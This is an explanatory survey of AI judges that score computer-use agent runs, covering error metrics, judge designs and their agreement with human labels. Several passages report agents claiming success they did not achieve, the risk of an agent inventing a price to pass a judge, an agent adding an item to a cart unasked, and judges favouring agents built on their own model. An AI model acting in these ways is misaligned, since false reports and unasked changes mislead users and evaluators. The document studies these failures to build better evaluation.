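# Model-based judges for scoring computer-use agent trajectories

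## What a trajectory judge decides and how its errors are counted

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface by looking at the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. When no program can check whether the agent did what the user asked, researchers often give the screenshots and action log from the attempt to a second model, called a judge, which answers yes or no. They use judges to score agents on benchmarks, to tell an agent whether it has finished, and to supply the rewards from which agents learn.

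### The agent and the record it leaves

At each step, an agent receives the user's instruction and a screenshot, and it returns an action: a click at some coordinates, a keyboard shortcut, text to type, a scroll, a drag, or a signal that the task is done or impossible. The computer carries out the action, and the loop repeats with a new screenshot. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 tasks on desktops, phones and the web, allows agents up to 300 steps on a single device. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, reached an average success rate of 68.5%, compared with 77.3% for people. The median task in *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

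A trajectory is the record of one attempt at a task: the instruction, the screenshots, the actions and any reasoning the agent wrote down before acting. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 1,302 web-agent runs with expert labels, defines the steps as observations alternating with the agent's reasoning and chosen action, ending with an observation. In this dataset, an observation includes a screenshot and an accessibility tree, which is a structured text description of the screen that lists buttons, fields and links with their names and states. Browsers and operating systems produce these trees for screen readers and similar tools. A tree can contain page structure and hidden attributes that a screenshot lacks, but some applications provide an incomplete tree or none, which is why Shen and colleagues ran their experiments on screenshots alone.

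A judge is a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) or a plain language model that reads a trajectory and decides whether the agent completed the task. Some papers call it a verifier, an auditor or a reward model. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, define it as a function that maps a goal and a trajectory to a result, in the simplest case 0 or 1. Most judges also give a reason. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, a benchmark that tests judges on 1,019 trajectories, ask for a brief explanation followed by the word SUCCESS or FAIL. They also caution the judge that the agent may claim a success it did not achieve, and that a logged action may never have taken effect. The judge therefore has to infer the state of the computer from a partial recording of it.

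### When a script can decide

A programmatic checker is a script that a benchmark's authors write for one task and run once the agent has stopped. It inspects files, databases or web pages. Shen and colleagues express the rule as $R(\tau) = g(s_T)$, so the result for trajectory $\tau$ depends only on $s_T$, the final state of the machine. A checker can therefore open a saved file and read a value that never appeared on screen. But it needs access to that machine, so it can't score an old collection of recordings for which no machine remains.

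Suppose the instruction is "Book a table for two at an Italian restaurant near the office on Friday evening." A 7 p.m. reservation at one trattoria satisfies it, and so does an 8 p.m. reservation at another two streets away, made through a different website. Anyone writing a script to check the result has to decide in advance which restaurants are near enough and when evening begins, and the script has to find the reservation in whichever booking system the agent used. The script will fail good runs if it accepts only one restaurant and time, while checking only for a reservation for two would let it pass a table booked for Saturday.

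Rosset and colleagues raise a harder version, in which the user asks the agent to book a table through Resy and it uses OpenTable instead. They assume that most users care about getting the table and would be flexible about the platform unless they said otherwise. Another group could reasonably assume the opposite.

Scripted checkers can fail correct runs and pass incorrect ones. Lù and colleagues describe a WebArena benchmark question about the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent answered in a full sentence that named Acadia National Park, but the script accepted only the name and marked the run as a failure. XLANG Lab and collaborators give the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route, where the checker inspects only the waypoints and would therefore pass a driving route. Some outputs can't be checked by a script at all. In *AgentHorizon*, a test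 of judges on long recordings, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) mention a logo that fulfils the request without matching a reference image pixel for pixel. A benchmark can also combine scripts with model-based judges. *OSWorld 2.0* uses scripts wherever possible, and model-based judging contributes 11.53% of the total score.

Checkers also take work to write. *OSWorld* (2024), an earlier desktop benchmark, needed 134 different evaluation scripts for 369 tasks, and rounds of checking and repair took more than 400 hours. Shen and colleagues report spending about 2,400 person-hours building their 300 tasks, including starting states and checkers, and 400 more on double-checking, or roughly nine hours per task. Once a task's script exists, however, it can score any number of runs with almost no further effort.

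### What human review costs

Human review takes time on every run. For *OSReward*, three annotators independently read every screenshot, thought and action in each trajectory. They agreed unanimously on 75% of the 1,128 trajectories, and senior reviewers settled the other 282. The team discarded 109 trajectories for quality problems, leaving 1,019. The work took roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes per remaining trajectory. Sun and colleagues also built a training set of about 100,000 judged trajectories. Labelling those by hand at the same rate would take nearly 80,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work for one person.

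A narrower question takes less time to answer. In *AgentHorizon*, reviewers spent 212.5 hours on 850 recordings, or 15 minutes each, but they only had to confirm that a recording did not satisfy an instruction its maker had meant it to miss. Labelling individual steps takes far longer. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark which part of the task each step served and whether it made progress, which took between 5 and 20 hours per task and more than 5,000 person-hours for 305 tasks.

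### Outcome verdicts and process scores

An outcome verdict is a yes-or-no decision on whether the user's goal was achieved. Rosset and colleagues put the question as whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. A process score is a graded rating of how well the agent carried out the parts of the task, whatever the final result. They compute it from a rubric, a list of criteria derived from the task, each worth a number of points:

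$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\text{points earned on the criteria that apply}}{\text{maximum points on the criteria that apply}}$$

An agent can earn a high process score and still fail on outcome when something outside its control prevents success. If every Italian restaurant near the office is full on Friday, an agent that searches properly and reports this can earn a process score of 1.0, but the outcome verdict is failure because the user has no table. Login walls, sites that block automated visitors and out-of-stock products have the same effect. A wrong date counts against both the process score and the outcome verdict because the agent could have avoided it.

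Wang and colleagues want process scores for another reason, to give credit for partial progress. On a task with nine or ten dependent parts, an outcome check gives zero to an agent that fails at the ninth part, just as it does to one that fails at the first. The measures below apply to outcome verdicts. To use them on process scores, researchers first have to choose a cut-off, which Rosset and colleagues set at 0.8.

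### Counting a judge's errors

Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with a reference, usually human labels. For example, if 30 of 100 runs truly succeeded, a judge might accept 27 of the 30 successes and 14 of the 70 failures.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Run failed | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 41 | 59 | 100 |

All the common measures come from these four counts.

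| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are right | (27 + 56) / 100 | 83% |
| Success recall | share of true successes the judge accepts | 27 / 30 | 90% |
| Fail recall | share of true failures the judge rejects | 56 / 70 | 80% |
| False-positive rate | share of true failures the judge accepts | 14 / 70 | 20% |
| Precision | share of accepted runs that truly succeeded | 27 / 41 | 66% |
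| Balanced accuracy | mean of success recall and fail recall | (90% + 80%) / 2 | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | agreement beyond what chance would give | (0.83 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536) | 0.63 |

This judge is lenient, meaning that it accepts failed runs (20%) more often than it rejects successful ones (10%). Sun and colleagues found that most of the judges they tested were also lenient. The accepted failures are typically false successes, which are runs that did not fulfil the instruction but look finished or are reported as finished by the agent.

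The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both depend on the 14 failed runs that the judge accepted. The false-positive rate is the share of all 70 failures that were accepted, which is 20%. For someone collecting the accepted runs, the relevant total is 41, of which the 14 failures make up 34%, so precision is 66%.

Cohen's kappa needs one more step. The judge accepts 41% of runs and 30% of runs succeed. If the verdicts had no connection with the truth, the two would still coincide on success in 0.41 × 0.30 = 12.3% of cases and on failure in 0.59 × 0.70 = 41.3%, together 53.6%. Kappa is the observed agreement minus this chance agreement, divided by the most that the difference could be:

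$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Accuracy alone is misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other. On the same 100 runs, a judge that labels every run a failure would be 70% accurate, but its balanced accuracy would be 50% and its kappa 0. Sun and colleagues made a harder subset with the same 30/70 split, where their best judge had an accuracy of 69.7%, no higher than if it had labeled every run a failure. Its balanced accuracy was also 69.7%, however, so it was distinguishing successes from failures. Conversely, if 90 of 100 runs succeed, a judge that labels every run a success is 90% accurate but catches no failures.

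Even for a judge whose two recalls stay fixed, the other figures move with the share of runs that succeed. The judge from the worked example would look like this on three different sets of runs:

| True successes | Accuracy | Precision | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 19% | 85% | 0.25 |
| 30% | 83% | 66% | 85% | 0.63 |
| 90% | 89% | 98% | 85% | 0.53 |

With a weak agent that succeeds one time in twenty, four out of five runs the judge accepts are failures, although its accuracy barely changes. Precision and kappa measured on one benchmark therefore do not apply to another with a different success rate. The two recalls transfer better, provided failures are about equally hard to spot on both.

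Raw agreement and kappa can rank two sets of labels in opposite orders. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of people judged whether agents had fully completed their tasks. They agreed on 98.6% of one agent's runs, with a kappa of 0.86, and on 97.7% of another's, with a higher kappa of 0.88. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 90% for the first agent and 81% for the second, so the raters' agreement could exceed chance by less on the first agent's runs.

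Human labels are an imperfect reference. Rosset and colleagues had two people label the same 103 web runs, who agreed on the outcome 79.6% of the time (kappa 0.57) and on the process 72.8% of the time (kappa 0.45). A judge with a kappa of 0.57 against such outcome labels agrees with them about as well as a second person would.

Labelling rules also differ. The *OSReward* annotators failed any run whose answer the agent had not obtained or verified through the environment, even when the answer was correct. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues re-read 30 runs that the *AgentRewardBench* annotators had marked as successful and judged 8 to be failures under the stricter guidelines. This was one reader and a small sample, but it suggests that some of a judge's apparent errors are disagreements about what counts as success.

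### Which error costs most

When a judge scores a benchmark, accepted failures usually do the most damage because they inflate the result. Unless someone corrects for its errors, the judge in the worked example would report a success rate of 41% for an agent whose true rate is 30%. A wrong acceptance is also worse when an agent uses a judge to check its own work, known as self-verification, because the agent stops and the user has no table on Friday, whereas a wrong rejection mostly leads to extra steps. In training, an accepted failure teaches the agent to repeat it, while a rejected success only wastes a good example. *AgentRewardBench* therefore uses precision as its main measure.

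## How judges turn screenshots and action logs into a verdict

An agent that takes 50 steps leaves about 50 screenshots and 50 logged actions, often with a few sentences of reasoning before each action. A judge that reads too little of this record can miss the step where the run went wrong, while one that reads all of it has to find that step among dozens of similar screens. The designs below differ in how much the judge reads and whether it works from a written list of requirements. All of them work from a recording, although some newer judges can also query the machine itself.

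### Judging from the last screenshot

In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (2024), Pan, Zhang and colleagues gave their judge the instruction, the full list of actions and, in most experiments, only the final screenshot. Adding earlier screenshots had not improved results in preliminary tests, probably because models at the time handled long inputs poorly.

They compared two ways of reading that screenshot. In the first, GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that takes images as well as text, received the screenshot, the actions and the instruction, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In the second, a smaller vision-language model described the screenshot in words, and a text-only model decided from the description, the actions and the instruction. The two-model version could run cheaply on open models, and a person could read the description to see what the verdict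 was based on. But if the description left out a detail, the text-only model could not recover it.

To get fuller descriptions, the team fine-tuned the captioning model, Qwen-VL-chat, on 1,263 screenshots paired with descriptions that GPT-4V drafted and people corrected. They also gave it the output of text-recognition software. They withheld the user's instruction from the captioner because, when given the instruction, it more often described page elements that were relevant to the task but not on the screen.

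| Accuracy | GPT-4V alone | Qwen-VL-chat alone | Captioner + Mixtral | Captioner + GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, against scripts | 80.6% | 68.0% | 74.4% | 82.1% |
| Android, against human labels | 90.6% | 70.2% | 92.9% | 89.8% |

A captioner paired with a text model scored highest on both benchmarks, though the best text model differed between them, and GPT-4V alone came within 2.3 points on each. The agent completed only about 15% of the WebArena tasks, so a judge that labelled every run a failure would have been about 85% accurate there, more accurate than all four judges.

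Pan and colleagues sampled 30 wrong verdicts from each WebArena judge and traced only 5–10% to a misread screenshot or a lost detail. Faulty reasoning caused about half the errors of the GPT-4 and GPT-4V judges and about 70% of the errors of the judge that used Mixtral, an open text model. Most of the rest came from ambiguous tasks. About 10% of the correct verdicts also rested on incorrect reasoning.

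The final screenshot may contribute less to such a judge than expected. Lù and colleagues built a simpler judge that reads the agent's reasoning, its actions and the final state of the page, then answers in one model call. With GPT-4o mini and the final screenshot, 64.5% of the runs the judge accepted were true successes. With neither a screenshot nor an accessibility tree, 60.7% were. Only about 27% of all runs in the collection had succeeded, so the judge was getting most of its information from the agent's own text.

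The last screenshot can also leave out choices the agent made earlier. In the restaurant example, the confirmation page might show the name and time but not the number of guests, which the agent chose three screens before.

### Reading every screenshot and the agent's answer

Three months before that work appeared, He, Yao and colleagues (2024) had tried giving the judge more images. *WebVoyager* presented a web agent they had built and a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. Fewer than a quarter of the tasks had a stable answer that a script could match, so they used GPT-4V as the judge. It received the instruction, the agent's final answer and the last $k$ screenshots, but no action log. The team varied $k$ on 300 runs that people had also labelled.

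| Screenshots shown | Runs the judge accepted | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 1 | 47.7% | 75.3% | 0.51 |
| Last 2 | 55.3% | 79.7% | 0.59 |
| Last 3 | 54.3% | 81.3% | 0.62 |
| All | 58.3% | 85.3% | 0.70 |

The kappa of 0.70 matched the agreement among the three human annotators before they discussed their differences. Showing the judge every screenshot was practical because He et al. stopped the agent after 15 steps. Many later agents run far longer, and the version of this judge that Rosset et al. describe keeps only the last 30 screenshots by default.

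The judge needs the agent's final answer because many tasks are questions, such as what a two-year protection plan costs. The prompt tells the judge to trust the screenshots if they contradict the answer, but to "choose to believe the content" if the answer includes something that no screenshot shows. An agent could therefore invent a price and pass if none of its screenshots showed the real one.

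The team also ran the agent on three models and had each model judge all the runs. Every judge gave its highest success rate to the agent built on the same model. Claude 3 Opus scored its own agent at 61.6% and the other two at about 55%, while GPT-4V scored the Claude agent lowest, at 52.8%.

### WebJudge: choosing which screenshots to read

By 2025 some agents were producing runs too long for judges that read only the last screenshot and for judges that read them all. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) had people label the runs of six web agents on 300 tasks, then tested existing judges against those labels. OpenAI's Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots in a run, and on its longer runs both kinds of judge agreed with people much less often.

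Their own design, WebJudge, works in three steps:

1. A model reads the instruction and lists its key points, which are the requirements it states explicitly. For a restaurant search these might be a location and a minimum rating.
2. The model looks at each screenshot separately, describes it, and scores from 1 to 5 how much it matters for those key points. WebJudge keeps the screenshots that score 3 or more.
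3. The model reads the instruction, the key points, the selected screenshots with the reasons for selecting them, and the complete action log, and answers "success" or "failure".

WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer. Some agents don't return one, and Xue and colleagues found that false statements in final answers were a main reason the WebVoyager judge accepted failed runs. They also expected a judge that mostly read screenshots instead of model-written text to show less favouritism towards related models. Because it ignores the answer, WebJudge can't tell whether an agent that reached the right page then reported the right price.

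The prompt for the last step also defines success strictly. If the user asks for items between $25 and $200 and the agent sets the filter to $0–$200, the run fails. If the user asks for the "cheapest" item, the agent normally has to use the site's sort function. The version of the prompt written for the team's own benchmark counts a search that correctly returns no results as a success, but the general-purpose version omits this rule, so the choice of prompt could decide the verdict.

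With OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with the human labels on 85.7% of runs, compared with 79.5% for the last-screenshot judge and 78.7% for the WebVoyager judge. The team also trained a small model, WebJudge-7B, to score the screenshots, which reduced the calls to a large model from two plus one per screenshot to two. WebJudge-7B reached 87.0% agreement overall and between 84.3% and 87.3% on the three agents whose runs the team had kept out of the training data.

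Later tests of these early designs were less favourable. Rosset and colleagues measured kappas of 0.31 and 0.13 for the WebVoyager judge on two new sets of runs, and 0.44 and 0.26 for WebJudge. Lù and colleagues found that only about 68% of the runs accepted by the last-screenshot judge had succeeded.

Long runs may also be a bigger problem for WebJudge than its original tests suggested. In those tests, agreement stayed fairly high on Operator runs of up to 80 steps. *GUIDE* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested WebJudge on e-commerce runs at Alibaba and found that it was 92.9% accurate on runs shorter than 10 steps and 75.0% accurate on runs of 50 to 80 steps. Only 18.2% of those long runs had succeeded, so a judge that rejected all of them would have been 82% accurate.

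Researchers still use the design. *StructAgent* (2026), a paper on agents for long tasks, scored its web runs with a WebJudge-style prompt and the open model Qwen3.5-27B. On a validation set of 150 runs, this judge agreed with people on 129, accepted 7 failed runs and rejected 14 successful ones. The paper reports 4.7% false positives, which is 7 divided by all 150 runs. The false-positive rate as defined above would be higher because it divides by the number of failed runs only.

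### The Universal Verifier: writing the rubric

WebJudge's key points are a short list of requirements that the model considers together when giving its verdict. Rosset and colleagues, in a project by Microsoft Research and the browser company Browserbase, developed this idea into a scored rubric. Their judge, the Universal Verifier, uses about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts to produce a process score, an outcome verdict and a diagnosis of what went wrong. They estimate that better rubrics accounted for roughly half of its improvement in kappa during development.

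A model writes the rubric from the task instruction alone, before any model looks at the run. In early versions, a single call wrote the rubric and scored the run against it, and the model tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met.

The process score is the points earned divided by the points available, so an unnecessary criterion can lower it. The team found that models often wrote "phantom criteria", requirements that the user never stated and the task doesn't need. One task asked for a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and for songs by its performers on Spotify. The old rubric also awarded points for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. An agent that had done what the user asked scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without those three criteria it scored 5 out of 6, or 0.83, above the cut-off of 0.8.

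Cascading errors occur when one mistake loses the agent points on several criteria. The Universal Verifier avoids this by scoring each criterion on whether the agent acted reasonably given the information it had at that point. In one task, a user asked for the members of \*NSYNC and the Backstreet Boys, and for the net worth of the member with the longest last name. The agent chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer. It lost points for that choice, but not on the next criterion, finding the net worth of the person it had identified. The run still fails on outcome because the user received the wrong person's net worth.

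The rubric marks requirements that apply only in certain circumstances as conditional criteria. One user asked for the price of a window seat on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi on particular dates, or confirmation that there were no such flights. The rubric gave 2 points for running the search, 7 for establishing whether there were direct flights, and 4 for reporting the seat price, with the last 4 counting only if flights were available. Flights were available, and the agent earned 2, 7 and 1 points, for a score of 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no flights, an agent that said so could have scored 9/9. If the price criterion had always counted, that agent would have scored 9/13, or 0.69, because it had no price to report.

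An agent loses process points for controllable failures, such as miscounting or giving up after one attempt. It loses none for obstacles outside its control, which the paper calls uncontrollable failures, as long as it reports them clearly.

An agent that stops at the checkout page succeeds on both process and outcome if the user hasn't given it permission to buy. If the user has given permission, the agent has left the task unfinished and fails on both.

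### Matching screenshots to criteria

WebJudge gives each screenshot one relevance score for the whole task. The Universal Verifier scores every screenshot against every criterion, which produces a matrix of scores. In one run, the task was to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buy it on Amazon. The tenth screenshot scored 10 for identifying the product and 0 for both Amazon criteria. The last screenshot scored 0 for identifying the product, 6 for finding it on Amazon and 10 for progress towards buying it.

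For each criterion, the program keeps the highest-scoring screenshots, up to five in the paper's example. If two are tied, it takes the later one, which is more likely to show the current state of the page. A model then examines each selected screenshot and notes what it shows about that criterion. Because screenshots are selected separately for each criterion, one that matters for only a small requirement can still reach the judge.

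The Universal Verifier scores the rubric twice. The first pass uses only the text of the agent's actions and claims. The second adds the evidence from the screenshots, which overrides anything the agent said. Rosset and colleagues keep the passes separate because a model that can see the screenshots may use them to fill gaps in the agent's account and overlook a claim the agent had no basis for making. If the two scores differ, the model checks the claim more closely.

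In one run, the agent had to summarise the performance of an image-captioning model. It had opened the research abstract, which reported a 2.8% improvement on a standard measure, but its answer gave 6.2%. The Universal Verifier caught the error, which, according to the paper, people would be likely to miss.

The judge also penalises some claims that no screenshot contradicts. An agent fails if it states a price that appears nowhere in the run, whereas the WebVoyager prompt would have let the judge accept the price. An agent also fails if it hasn't looked at everything it needed to. One agent, asked for the highest-ranked ice hockey team in the NHL's Western Conference, checked only one of the conference's two divisions. However, if none of a business's pages shows a way to book, the agent can reasonably treat that as evidence that online booking isn't available.

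### Side effects and the outcome verdict

A rubric written in advance can't list everything an agent might do wrong, so a separate pass looks for lasting changes that the user did not ask for. In one case, the user wanted to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor at Amazon and AutoZone, and the agent put the sensor in the shopping cart. Such side effects almost always lead to a failed outcome, but they reduce the process score only in proportion to their severity.

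The last step is a separate model call that gives the outcome verdict. The rescoring, the side-effect pass and the outcome verdict can vary between runs, so the program can repeat all three several times and take the median process score and the majority outcome.

The Universal Verifier needed 65 model calls, without any voting, to judge one run with 47 screenshots and three criteria. It used 3 calls to write the rubric, check it and do a first round of scoring, 47 to rate the screenshots, 10 to extract evidence from the selected ones, and 5 for the remaining steps. The rating calls can run in parallel and use a smaller model. WebJudge would need 49 calls for the same run, and the WebVoyager judge would need one. The Universal Verifier uses more calls, but it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

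### Can an AI agent design the judge?

The paper's first author developed the Universal Verifier over three weeks and 32 experiments, reading runs it had misjudged and revising its prompts and code. The team then tested whether Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could do the same work using Claude Opus 4.6. They deleted all the prompts, kept the code, and gave the agent the general design principles. Each change had to raise the outcome kappa without raising the false-positive rate, or the system automatically undid it. A second agent checked that the first wasn't copying test cases into the prompts.

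The AI agent finished its experiments in about a day, or 5% of the time the expert took. Its kappa levelled off at around 0.55, compared with about 0.7 for the expert's version. The paper describes this as roughly 70% of expert quality, although the ratio of the rounded kappas is nearer 80%.

The AI agent mostly adjusted thresholds and tightened the wording for individual errors, while the expert looked for a general rule behind them. For example, the expert noticed that the judge was failing runs over trivial points, such as an agent's unproven assumption that most Coursera courses can be audited for free, so the expert wrote a rule that separated minor complaints from critical failures. Changes of this kind produced the largest gains.

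When the AI agent started from the expert's finished prompts, it improved on the expert's best result. Its most effective change was to show the rubric score to the model that gives the outcome verdict. If a run had earned at least 95% of its points, that model had to name a specific critical problem before it could mark the run as a failure.

The size of this improvement is uncertain. With identical prompts, kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 from one attempt to the next. The system rejected one set of changes because kappa fell. It accepted the same changes two attempts later, after a new baseline measurement showed that an earlier high score was partly luck. The agent also tuned and tested the judge on the same 140 runs, so some of the gain may not carry over to other runs. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can make small refinements quickly, and a newer model might do better at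 the larger design decisions.

### Dividing a run into milestones

Other teams break long runs into parts. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent "evidence dilution", its term for many small successes hiding the one failure that decides the outcome. Its judge uses four model roles. A Selector picks out the milestones, which for taking a photo might be opening the camera and pressing the shutter. A Verifier checks each milestone using the screenshots from just before and after the action. A Reviewer looks for missing milestones or standards that are too easy to meet, and can send the work back. A Judge then reads the whole exchange and gives the verdict.

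The team tested the design on 1,409 runs from desktops, phones and the web, using the verdicts of the benchmarks' own scripts as the reference. With the open model Qwen3-VL-235B, its accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 79.6% for a judge that read only the last two screenshots. They then removed or replaced one role at a time:

| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Success recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete design | 88.0% | 92.8% | 82.3% |
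| Check every step, not just milestones | 83.3% | 79.7% | 88.9% |
| No Reviewer | 86.9% | 85.7% | 88.4% |
| Accept only if every milestone passes | 52.5% | 89.7% | 5.0% |

Checking every step lowered precision by 13 points, as one would expect if successes on routine steps obscured failures on important ones. The Reviewer made the judge stricter, so it accepted fewer failed trajectories but also rejected more successful ones. Li and colleagues preferred this tradeoff because they wanted to use the verdicts for training.

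A judge shouldn't require every milestone to pass, because agents often recover from mistakes or reach the goal by another route. The strict rule in the last row rejected 95% of the successful runs.

GUIDE, by Zhai and colleagues, divides the run itself into subtasks. A model first makes this split from the action log, without screenshots. A second step examines the screenshots of each subtask, labels it a success, a partial success or a failure, and explains any mistakes. A final model call combines these reports, again without requiring every subtask to have succeeded. On the runs from Alibaba, the team's own company, GUIDE's accuracy was 95.8%, compared with 90.5% for WebJudge, and it stayed between 93% and 98% at every run length.

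### What each design reads

All the judges in the table also read the user's instruction. The number of screenshots in the run is $M$.

| Design | Screenshots used | Text from the run | Requirements listed first | Model calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-screenshot judge (2024) | Usually only the last | Action log | None | 1, or 2 with a captioner |
| WebVoyager judge (2024) | All, or the last $N$ | Final answer, no action log | None | 1 |
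| WebJudge (2025) | Those scoring at least 3 out of 5 for relevance | Action log, no final answer | Key points | $M + 2$ |
| Universal Verifier (2026) | The most relevant for each criterion | Action log and final answer | Scored rubric | 65 in an example with $M = 47$ |
| OS-Themis (2026) | Before and after each milestone | Actions and the agent's notes | None; milestones chosen after reading the run | Depends on milestones and review rounds |
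| GUIDE (2026) | Those from each subtask, plus the final state | Action log | None; subtasks taken from the action log | One per subtask, plus 2 |

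## Agreement with human raters on real agent runs

The most direct way to test a judge is to collect real agent runs, ask people to label them, and count how often the judge agrees with the labels. Four research groups did this between April 2025 and July 2026, and their results can look contradictory. In one collection, 30% of the runs that the best judge accepted were failures, while in another the best judge accepted only 1% of the failures. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers chose the runs and how people labelled them.

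### The runs and the people who labelled them

For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù and colleagues ran agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL on 351 tasks from five web benchmarks. The tasks ranged from online shopping to updating records in ServiceNow, a business software platform. Six web-agent researchers read the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and could open the website when the screenshots weren't enough. They discussed unclear cases until they agreed on a label. To measure agreement, a second person labelled only the GPT-4o agent's runs on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, and matched the first on success 89.3% of the time.

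*CUARewardBench* (2025), by Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, covers desktop software. The team selected 272 existing runs by seven agents on OSWorld so that about half were successes. It left out tasks that no agent had solved, tasks that at least eight of the ten agent configurations had solved, and runs of 25 steps or more. OSWorld has a scoring script for each of these tasks, but the team had people label the runs. A run counted as a success only if it left the computer in the requested state without harmful changes that someone would have to undo.

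Rosset and colleagues' collection, CUAVerifierBench, has two parts, both made up of runs from Fara-7B, a small web agent developed at Microsoft. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, following the guidelines the team had used to design the Universal Verifier. The other 106 runs are on Online-Mind2Web, the 300-task benchmark from Xue and colleagues. Outside annotators managed by Browserbase labelled these after practising on 10 runs with known answers. Two people labelled each run, and a third broke ties.

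For *OSReward*, Sun and colleagues collected new runs on new tasks. Annotators drafted about 1,500 instructions, and other annotators kept about 800 after checking them. Agents from the Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen families then attempted these tasks, taking up to 100 steps on each. An automatic filter removed runs that had crashed or that websites had persistently blocked. Six computer-science graduate students tried out the software, then labelled the remaining runs. Three of them judged each run and wrote down their reasons. Senior reviewers settled disagreements by discussing each case rather than by majority vote.

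| Collection | Runs | Platform | Agents | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | 1,302 | Web | 4 | 27% |
| *CUARewardBench* | 272 | Ubuntu desktop | 7 | 51% |
| Rosset and colleagues, in-house labels | 140 | Web | 1 | 58% |
| Rosset and colleagues, outside labels | 106 | Web | 1 | 27%, later 16% |
| Sun and colleagues | 1,019 | Web, Windows, Ubuntu, Android | 4 model families | 43% |

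The success shares for CUAVerifierBench are calculated from its published error rates. The outside annotators' success share fell because some of them changed their verdicts after reading the judge's reasoning.

### Why the best web judge reached only 70% precision

Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges on their web runs. Precision, the share of accepted runs that had succeeded, was highest, at 69.8%, for their own single-call judge, which used GPT-4o and the accessibility tree of the final page. That judge accepted 83.1% of the true successes. Precision was lowest, at 52.5%, for a judge from an earlier project, NNetNav, which summarises each change between pages and then rates the run from 1 to 5.

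Precision also depended on the tasks. The same GPT-4o judge reached 94.6% on WorkArena, a set of basic ServiceNow tasks, but 63.0% on WorkArena++, where each task has several parts.

Errors of this size can reverse the ranking of two agents. On WebArena, human raters found that the GPT-4o agent completed 42.3% of its tasks and the Qwen2.5-VL agent 33.3%. The GPT-4o judge scored them at 50.0% and 52.6%.

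As the earlier worked example showed, precision falls when few runs succeed. If $s$ is the share of runs that succeeded, $r$ the success recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,r}{s\,r + (1-s)\,f}$$

With $s$ = 0.27, $r$ = 0.831 and a precision of 0.698, $f$ is about 0.13, so the judge accepted roughly 13% of the failures. On a collection with equal numbers of successes and failures, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.86.

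However, many of the failures were probably easy to spot. Rosset and colleagues later counted 707 runs in this collection in which the agent had used up its allowed steps. The annotators had marked 663 of them as failures, 70% of all the failures. A judge can often see that such an agent never finished. The other 283 failures came from agents that stopped on their own. If all the wrongly accepted runs were in this group, the judge accepted about 45% of these 283 failures. The rate for this group is therefore probably between 13% and 45%, and it matters more than the overall rate for anyone judging agents that usually finish.

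### Desktop runs with equal numbers of successes and failures

For *CUARewardBench*, the Youtu-Agent Team tested seven open models as judges. The strongest was GLM-4.5V, which has 106 billion parameters. The team ran it with two prompts from earlier projects. With the ZeroGUI prompt, the judge must describe each screenshot and then decide whether the run succeeded. With the SE-WSM prompt, it must also identify unnecessary steps, find the first error and suggest a better action.

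| GLM-4.5V with | Accuracy | Precision | Success recall | Fail recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI prompt | 82.0% | 76.8% | 92.8% | 70.7% |
| SE-WSM prompt | 80.1% | 82.9% | 77.0% | 83.5% |

With the SE-WSM prompt, the false-positive rate fell from 29% to 17% and the share of successful runs rejected rose from 7% to 23%, while accuracy barely changed. The team suggests that a judge that has to look for errors is more likely to fail a successful run over a small imperfection. A model's false-positive rate can therefore change a great deal with its prompt.

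Small models did much worse. With the ZeroGUI prompt, Qwen2.5-VL was 62.1% accurate with 7 billion parameters, 72.8% with 32 billion and 71.0% with 72 billion. Special training didn't necessarily help. One 7-billion-parameter model was trained to judge on 860 runs from only 43 Chrome tasks. It accepted 20.1% of the successful runs and was 54.8% accurate overall, slightly worse than the model without this training when given the same prompt.

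Papers that use a judge to train an agent sometimes include their own small check of the judge, and the results can look much better. *Planner Matters!* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen2.5-VL-32B to score each web run as a failure, a partial success or a full success. Three people scored 100 runs on the same scale, and the judge's score matched theirs 88.3% of the time. In the desktop test, the same model was 73% to 75% accurate on a simpler yes-or-no question. The tasks and prompts differed, so the two figures don't conflict, but the 88.3% is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs received each score. It also can't be a share of 100 runs, though it would fit 265 matches out of 300 individual ratings.

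### Giving the older judges a stronger model

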